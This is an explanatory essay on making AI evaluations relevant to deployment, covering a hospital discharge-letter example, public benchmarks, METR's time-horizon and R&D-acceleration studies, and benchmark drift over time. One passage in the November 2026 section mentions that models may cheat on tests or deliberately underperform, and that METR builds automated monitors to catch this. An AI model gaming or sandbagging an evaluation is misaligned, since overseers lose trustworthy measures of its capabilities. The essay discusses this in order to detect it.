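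*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for the next two steps. People who run, use or are affected by a system tell the evaluator what matters to them, and the evaluator defines it explicitly before choosing any test. Holmes and colleagues argue that without this work, evaluators tend to credit the model with effects of the workflow or of people's incentives, and come to rely on numbers that look rigorous but have no stable relation to what happens in practice.

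At this hospital, junior doctors would use the assistant, usually near the end of a shift. It can read the ward notes and the drug chart but not the family doctor's records, so it can find out what a patient took before admission only if someone wrote it there. It can save drafts but not send them. A doctor signs every letter, and a pharmacist checks one in ten. Patient data must stay on the hospital's own servers, which rules out one of the three models before any testing.

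Some of this is in written policies, which Holmes and colleagues suggest a language model can summarise before the interviews begin. Informal workarounds and time pressure rarely appear in documents, so the evaluator usually has to ask staff about them.

### From worries to measures

A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as over-reliance, which an evaluator defines clearly enough to measure through indicators. Holmes and colleagues illustrate the step with a rail operator that uses AI to rank job applicants. Its staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and the evaluator would list this under productivity. The hospital's list could look like this:

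| What staff ask | Construct | Indicator | Where to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the family doctor get the right drug list? | Medication accuracy | Serious errors per 100 letters, in drafts and in signed letters | Drafts on a computer, signed letters on the ward |
| Do tired doctors sign without reading? | Over-reliance | Share of planted errors that doctors catch | A simulation with fictional patients |
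| Does it save time or create rework? | Productivity | Minutes per letter, including later corrections | On the ward |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Accountability | Whether doctors and managers give the same answer | Interviews |

The last column matters because a computer test is enough for some constructs but not for those that depend on how people react. Holmes and colleagues record these choices in a Context Brief, along with the main uncertainties and the "linking mechanisms", the ways a system's behaviour could lead to an outcome through the people who use it. For example, busy recruiters at the rail operator might simply accept the top-ranked applicants, and a fluent draft might make a tired doctor on the ward check less carefully.

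Users' trust in a model can reverse the conclusion an evaluator would draw from testing the model alone. Suppose a model drafts letters for doctors to check and sign. Serious medication errors appear in 8 in 100 drafts, and doctors catch three quarters of them, so 2 in 100 signed letters are wrong. A newer model makes such errors in only 4 in 100 drafts, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only 40% of them, so 2.4 in 100 signed letters are wrong. The newer model would score better on a test of the drafts, although slightly more of its signed letters contain errors.

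The rail example is hypothetical too, and Holmes and colleagues say the approach still needs trials in real deployments. So far, the case for context specification rests on reasoning, without evidence that it leads to better decisions. Holmes and colleagues also warn that many organisations lack the skills to apply it, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

### Watching the work

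*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes the fieldwork in more detail. Its contextual audit covers one application of a system, because no audit can check everything the system might produce. The auditor watches people use it, may interview them, and reads its documentation and the research behind its design. The auditor then creates test inputs the way users do and judges the outputs by how people use them.

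Harvey and colleagues cite two studies showing that a system's effects depend on how people use it. In one, judges rarely consulted a tool that predicted reoffending, so an audit of its predictions revealed little about what happened in court. In the other, audits of a child welfare tool overstated racial bias because caseworkers followed its advice selectively, which offset some of the bias. People can therefore make a system's effects better or worse than its outputs suggest.

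An evaluator who spends two days on a hospital ward might find that doctors copy yesterday's notes into today's, so a drug they stopped on Tuesday still appears in Friday's notes. A test with tidy notes would miss the resulting errors.

Fieldwork also raises the question of what the right answer is. Harvey and colleagues studied motion capture, in which software infers the position of a person's skeleton from the surface of the body. Even the length of a forearm has no agreed correct value, since it could mean the length of a bone nobody can see or the distance between two points on the skin. The researchers recommend symmetry, an approach from the sociology of science in which the auditor treats both measurements as provisionally true and investigates where they disagree, without assuming either is the standard.

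The hospital can give a pharmacist both the assistant's draft and the letter the doctor actually sent, without revealing who wrote which, and have the pharmacist check every disagreement against the patient's record. Marking the drafts against the doctors' letters would be less fair, because if a doctor forgot a drug and the assistant included it, the assistant's correct entry would count as an error.

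### Sampling the letters

The evaluator should draw test cases from the hospital's own discharges and hide everything that staff added to the record afterwards, including the original letter, so that the assistant can't copy the answer.

A purely random sample might contain few of the hardest cases. Suppose 90% of patients have short stays and 10% have long ones with many changes of medication. The evaluator tests 150 of each and finds serious errors in 9 short-stay drafts (6%) and 39 long-stay drafts (26%). The raw error rate is 48 of 300, or 16%, but long stays make up half the sample and only a tenth of the real work. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 26% = 8%. The separate rates are also useful, because the director could limit the assistant to short stays.

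Small samples provide little information about rare errors. If the evaluator tested 100 letters and found no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 300 letters without a serious error, that upper limit would be about 1%.

### Budget and elicitation

A model's score can rise when the evaluator lets it reason for longer, make several attempts or check its own work. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about an 89% chance in ten.

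Extra attempts at a task help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can often run a suite of tests on each version of a program. A hospital ward has no automatic test for a good letter, and a doctor who had to read five drafts would save no time. A score based on the best of five attempts could therefore be fair for the programmer's deployment but misleading for the ward's.

The hospital should test the assistant in the set-up it plans to pay for, such as a single draft costing ten cents. It should also test the best set-up it can build, perhaps with a second pass that compares each line of the draft with the drug chart. If the second set-up cuts errors from 8 in 100 drafts to 3, the cheaper set-up caused most of the original errors, and the director can consider paying for the extra pass. If errors hardly fall, the problem is more likely to lie in the model or the hospital's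 notes. For both set-ups, the evaluator should tune the prompts on letters kept out of the final test.

### The comparator and the report

The director needs to compare the assistant with current practice, in which doctors write the letters themselves and make some mistakes. She might also consider a cheaper alternative, such as a template that copies in the drug chart. In the trial, the evaluator should choose at random which letters doctors write with the assistant, because they might otherwise use it mainly for easy patients. The evaluator should also time the work instead of asking doctors how much time they saved, since experienced programmers in a 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

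Suppose doctors make serious medication errors in 3% of letters without the assistant and 2% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 3,800 letters in each group. A few hundred letters could be enough to show whether the assistant saves five minutes, but not whether it is safer. The evaluator should tell the director this before the trial starts, because she may want to set a margin of error she can accept, or expand the assistant's use gradually while pharmacists check more letters.

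The report can then fill the slots of the claim template from the start of the discussion:

> As of November 2026, version 4 of the assistant made serious medication errors in about 8% of drafts for this hospital's medical patients, compared with about 3% of letters that doctors wrote alone. It made one attempt per letter, at ten cents each, with the hospital's standard prompt and access to the ward notes and drug chart.

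Evaluators should state the limits next to the claim. The sample contained no surgical patients or children. The figure for drafts does not apply to signed letters, and the estimate that doctors catch three quarters of the errors comes from a simulation, in which they may have been more alert than usual. A new model or tool could make the result outdated.

### Benchmarks built from real work

An organisation that cannot run its own trial may look for a public benchmark that resembles its work. Two well-known benchmarks draw on professional tasks, and models score very differently on them.

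GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which require products such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

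Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. The index consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as design, software development and data analysis, and tests whether a paying client would accept the finished work. At first, the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's comparisons, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

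In autumn 2025, AI could do almost half of professional work or hardly any of it, depending on the benchmark. The gap is partly due to the kind of work tested. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, while many freelance projects involve video, audio or 3D models, which an agent has to make with specialised tools and check by eye or ear.

The size of the tasks matters too. A GDPval task comes with background files and requires a well-defined product, while a freelance project may have many parts, and a client may reject all of it because one part is unusable. If an agent did each part of a ten-part project acceptably 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 35% of such projects.

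The pass marks also differ. On GDPval, a model does well if an expert likes its work at least as much as a professional's, even if both have faults. On the Remote Labor Index, it has to produce work that a client would pay for.

Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. Hinchcliffe makes this point about the 41.3% score, which comes from a restricted sample of projects under particular testing conditions. A design studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index, and an accounting firm would probably learn more from GDPval. The hospital would learn little from either benchmark about how its doctors check drafts.

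### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can study their own staff at work. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

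The average therefore describes few teams well. A team that split its requests equally between those two types of work would have a 52% success rate, while a team that only wrote serving code would have a 25% success rate.

Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks agents are bad at and stop handing those over. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, which suggests that the first effect was present. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem but gradually stop resembling the researchers' work.

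The budget was also unusually large. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000. A university laboratory with the same model and a much smaller budget should not expect the same results.

The newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out limits in the September figures. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and OpenAI's success charts left out uncertain outcomes. If an agent succeeded at 40 out of 100 tasks, failed at 40 and left 20 in doubt, the chart would show 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Researchers were also running more experiments than before, but they had more computing power too, so the increase cannot all be attributed to agents.

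OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### How METR assessed Anthropic

A study of a whole company can try to measure that overall progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR asked how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no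 payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could put Anthropic's released and unreleased models on one timeline by using the date on which most employees gained access to each model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

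The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, such as those with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

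Most of the team estimated a rate of about double for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest of these.

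Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The two numbers can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose half the time needed to build a better model goes on work that employees now do 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs. The whole process would then be only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output if the code was of similar quality. Others at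 METR disagree with the assumptions.

Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said these details could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

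An earlier episode shows why the missing details matter. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. The confidential version of that report gave a central estimate only slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

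Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to more complex work. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### Objections to testing in one setting

Critics of context-indexed evaluation can find support in all these examples, most obviously for the complaint that the results do not transfer. A second hospital may keep its notes differently, and the discharge assistant could fail there. Contextualists, who favour results for named settings, can answer that a general score would not remove the difference between the hospitals and might hide it. A good Context Brief at least helps the second hospital see what it must retest. If that hospital uses the same kind of notes and drug chart but has less experienced doctors, the result for drafts may carry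 over while the result for signed letters does not. This works only if the first evaluator recorded the features that matter, and Holmes and colleagues say that which parts transfer still needs study.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. METR's assessment took roughly half a year of one person's working time, and answering the hospital's safety question would require thousands of letters. Contextualists can reduce the cost by using cheap computer tests wherever human reactions don't matter, and by spending more only on decisions with higher stakes. Holmes and colleagues also hope that evaluators will share libraries of constructs and scoring guides. Even so, a small clinic will probably have to rely on tests that someone else ran in another setting.

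An evaluator who chooses the setting can pick one that flatters the system. A vendor could test the assistant only on short stays, compare it with the hospital's slowest doctors and leave out the time doctors spend correcting its mistakes, all without making a false statement in its report. The best protection is to fix the decision, the sample and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, and to let the people a bad decision would harm help choose the criteria. Contextualists can add that developers also inflate scores on general benchmarks by training for them. If a report names its setting, readers can at least ask why the test left out long stays.

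The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is poor when the fault lies in the set-up. Readers make this mistake when they shorten a context-indexed result, such as "the assistant made errors in 8% of drafts under the stated conditions", to "AI can't write discharge letters". Careful wording avoids the mistake, but an evaluator who needs to know the most a model could do, such as a regulator worried about misuse, also has to test the strongest set-up that a determined user might build. That is a different setting and usually a more expensive one to test.

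The last complaint is that separate local tests give no basis for comparing models. If one hospital tests Alder on its letters and another tests Birch on different letters, nobody can tell which model is better. Within one hospital, the evaluator can solve this by running both models on the same 300 cases. This comparison may be more trustworthy than a leaderboard, because developers are unlikely to have trained on private letters. It becomes harder to maintain over several years, as the patients, the notes and the doctors' habits change. METR faced this difficulty inside a single company and relied on a pooled index to put Anthropic's old and new models on one scale.

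## Comparing models across years

The evaluation organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a programmer four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of those that take twelve hours. Lee (2026) lists both estimates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Between the two releases, scaffolds also improved, evaluators added much longer tasks, and many programmers began using AI in their own work.

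A comparison of two models from different years can measure how well they perform on the same tasks with the same tools, or how useful each was compared with the people and software available at the time. These comparisons can give different results. A translation program that performs as well in 2026 as it did in 2023 may still lose its customers if its rivals have improved.

### Old work and new work

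The mix of tasks can change the measured rate of progress as well as the ranking of models. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods, because a basket from the first year can give a different inflation rate than one from the last year.

A hypothetical software firm used a model called Maple in 2023 and one called Rowan in 2026. In 2023, 80% of its requests were for bug fixes and 20% were for new features. By 2026, only 40% were for bug fixes, because staff had started giving AI larger jobs. An evaluator tests both models on both types of task, with the same tools.

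| Invented results | Bug fixes | New features | Score with 2023 mix | Score with 2026 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple (2023) | 40% | 5% | 33% | 19% |
| Rowan (2026) | 90% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Growth per year | | | 34% | 47% |

Progress looks faster with the new mix because Maple was very bad at new features and the new mix contains more of them. In percentage points, however, the gain is larger with the old mix, at 47 compared with 41.

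The firm would have seen success rise from 33% to 60%, or 22% a year. This is slower than either of the other rates because the firm gave Rowan harder work than it had given Maple. The 2023 mix shows how much better Rowan would have done the firm's old work, and the 2026 mix shows how badly Maple would do the firm's present work. An evaluator who publishes a single growth rate should therefore state which mix it uses.

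### How METR measures a time horizon

METR compares models from different years on one scale, the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and the longest task takes around 30 hours.

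Next, they timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who attempted most of the tasks with the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

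Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the attempts. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

> chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As in pooled indices, the function σ turns a gap between capability and difficulty into a percentage. When a task is as long as the horizon, the gap is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the model's successes and failures.

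Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Because the curve of success rate against task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, these figures imply that the model would complete about 20% of tasks that take people four hours.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models against their release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

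A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

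### How people and tasks affect the trend

The measured length of a task depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A job that takes a maintainer an hour could therefore count as a task of five hours or more.

This would change every model's horizon, but it might not change the growth rate. If maintainers did every task ten times as fast as contractors, a rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 2 hours would become a rise from 6 minutes to 12 minutes, which is still one doubling. The growth rate changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

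SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, shows how errors in task length can distort a trend. Its task lengths are people's estimates, which were too low, particularly for the easiest problems. This shortened the weaker models' time horizons, so later progress looked faster. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled around every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

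*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to account for failed human attempts and uncertainty in human completion times. Including the failures made horizons 28–47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it had, the long tasks would look too short and the measured growth too slow.

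The choice of tasks can change the growth rate more. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 then fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Drew Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 models on METR's expanded set of 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

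METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical puzzles, likewise treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, and as dependent on the human baseline and the type of task. Horizons are easy to understand because they are expressed in human hours, but they are still context-dependent.

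### When models reach the end of the scale

Lee describes how MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from history to law, became saturated. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. Since 2024, leading models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

A time horizon has no maximum, so when a model saturates the task suite, its estimated horizon becomes more uncertain. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's suite had only 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval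 of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it.

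Very long tasks also raise the question of what counts as one task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide the problems among themselves. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months can be partly divided too. If so, an agent that reliably completes two-week tasks might be able to manage much larger projects, and the time one person would need would no longer be a good guide to difficulty. One of her colleagues suggested using the calendar time a large team would need instead.

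### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

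A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than the 89 days METR estimated in January. But the tasks had changed again, so the two figures can't show whether progress slowed. Changing tasks also make forecasts hard to judge. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March she raised it to over 100 hours, on the sorts of tasks METR was then using. The November figure of 27 hours looks closer to her first forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better.

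Measurement is getting harder partly because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Comparing models with those people is therefore less useful for distinguishing the strongest models. METR also has to check whether models cheat or deliberately underperform, and has been improving its automated monitors to detect both.

Tasks that require judgment are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too, so the results for the models of late 2026 don't show a fixed limit. But repeating a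 test every year costs more when it relies on expert judgment, and changes in the experts' standards could be mistaken for changes in the models.

Time horizons are measured on tasks that are tidier than ordinary work, which is an old problem. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. METR's tasks had 3.2 of them on average, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points. However, success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, at least among models from 2023 and 2024.

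*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with newer data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work at Google. The ratios are uncertain because he uses extrapolated horizons and staff choose which tasks to give their agents. But they are a strong reason not to read a horizon from one set of tasks as a forecast for another. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress appears mainly in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

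### How a fixed task changes difficulty

A test can become easier over the years even if its questions stay the same, because models may memorise answers that get into their training data. Suppose a model scored 60% on a 100-question test last year. If this year's model is no more capable but has memorised 20 of the answers, and it solves 60% of the other 80 questions, it will score 68%. A reader comparing the two scores would mistake the eight-point increase for progress in capability.

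METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. When it tests an open model on another company's computers, it looks for a company that stores none of the data. Keeping tasks private makes the results harder for outsiders to check, as with the private code that companies use to measure loss.

Tasks on live websites can change over time. A shop might redesign its checkout or stop selling the product that an agent was supposed to buy. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites are also likely to get better at blocking automated visitors. An agent with the same skills could therefore score worse in 2026 than in 2024.

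Repairing such a benchmark can introduce another difference. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that WebVoyager's creators did not keep it up to date. The company Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, and another company, Skyvern, rewrote many tasks in ways that made them easier. For example, an agent that solved 450 of 600 tasks would score 75%, but it would score 83% if 55 of the tasks it failed were removed.

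*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends formally removing tasks that have become impossible and recalculating all earlier scores. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a maintenance plan for another web benchmark. Its developers will regularly check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, record every change as a new version and archive the old versions. This makes old results easier to interpret, but someone must maintain the benchmark for as long as people use it.

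Better tools can also change how hard a task is for people. METR excludes attempts in which its programmers used AI tools it had not allowed. This keeps the unit steady, since an hour in the test means an hour without those tools. It also means the unit gradually stops matching an hour of ordinary programming. A task that takes eight hours in METR's test might take two in an office where everyone uses a coding assistant.

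### Checking that a test still measures the same thing

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to different groups of people. A mathematics test might include a question about baseball averages. American students may do better on it than equally able students from a country where few people watch baseball. The question measures knowledge of baseball as well as mathematics, so comparing the two groups' scores would be unfair.

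A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how psychologists check this. They start with an equation for each question:

> score on the question = starting point + loading × trait + noise

The trait is something psychologists cannot observe directly, such as mathematical ability. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and the starting point is the expected score when the trait is zero. Psychologists estimate both separately for each group. If the loadings or starting points differ by more than chance would explain, they reject the strong form of invariance. A weaker form requires only equal loadings, but it is not enough for comparing group averages, because different starting points could produce a gap between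 them.

Similar averages are not enough either. Personality tests often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the score for one of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model that answers 4 to both scores 4 and 2, an average of 3. That is close to the human average on many traits, but the answers don't measure how talkative the model is.

An evaluator could group models by release year, such as 2023 and 2026, and compare the results of models with the same overall ability from each group on each task. For example, a large 2023 model and a small 2026 model might each solve half of a private set of tasks. If the newer model also solved 80% of a public benchmark and the older one solved only 50%, the public scores would not reflect ability in the same way for both models. The answers might have leaked, or developers might have started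 training for that benchmark.

This check requires some tasks that already give a fair comparison. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) discusses the same problem in comparing versions of a benchmark in different languages. Language affects a model's overall performance, so the study had no clear way to match models on ability. It instead checked whether the tasks had the same order of difficulty in each language.

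An evaluator could compare years by ranking the same tasks by difficulty for 2023 models and again for 2026 models. A large change in the order would be a reason not to use a single scale for both years. But a stable order would not prove that the scale had stayed the same, because if every answer leaked into the training data, every task could become easier while the order stayed the same.

There is some evidence that tasks rank similarly by difficulty across older models. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.40 after the researchers accounted for task length, which suggests that the other factors that make a task hard are only moderately similar across models. Psychologists can recruit thousands of people, but evaluators have few models to study, and most of the leading ones come from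 a few companies that often train them in similar ways.

### METR's developer trial

METR's study of programmers shows how changes on the human side can affect a comparison. Between February and June 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This kept them from saving AI for the easiest tasks.

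METR (2026) reports in an update on its research that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

The slowdown is compatible with the rapid growth in time horizons because a model that does a job as well as a newcomer may still slow down an expert. The time horizons are based on people who were new to the task, while these developers were working on software they knew.

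The result also became outdated quickly. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had become much more capable since February. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe by the time of writing.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using the same method but paying $50 an hour. The data cover more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

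The main problem was the comparison with work done without AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to give up AI for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR did not allow AI, and another participant finished none of those tasks.

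One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If a developer has one task like that and another that takes two hours either way, AI reduces the total from 22 hours to four. But if the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no time saved.

The lower pay probably made people more selective too. Other developers found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so comparing times alone could be misleading.

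METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. The 18% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the speedup. In early 2025, METR could recruit developers who would do half of their tasks without AI. A year later, the developers who agreed to this were no longer typical, so the same rule against using AI produced a different comparison group.

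METR has considered several alternatives. It could give all developers the same tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks but would be less realistic than having them work on their own projects. It could run shorter trials and pay developers more. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but this would probably deter even more people and make effects harder to detect.

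### Options for comparing models over time

The most direct way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both in the same environment today. This works only if the old model is still available. Kwa and colleagues could no longer use the original GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest versions that OpenAI still offered. GPT-2 could not handle enough text to work in their scaffold, so they gave it a score of zero on the longer tasks. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but an old one may still handle too little text for a new scaffold. A new scaffold may also bring out abilities that nobody could use when the old model appeared, in which case the result shows what the model can do now rather than what it did for people at the time.

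Keeping an old environment unchanged makes it easier to compare models tested in different years. WebArena, for example, runs its own four web applications, so changes to live websites cannot affect its 812 tasks. GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, limits some questions to sources from a fixed period. According to *WebChoreArena* (2025), this makes the answers easier to reproduce but rules out many tasks that depend on current information. A frozen environment also becomes less like the real world over time, and developers have longer to train models for it.

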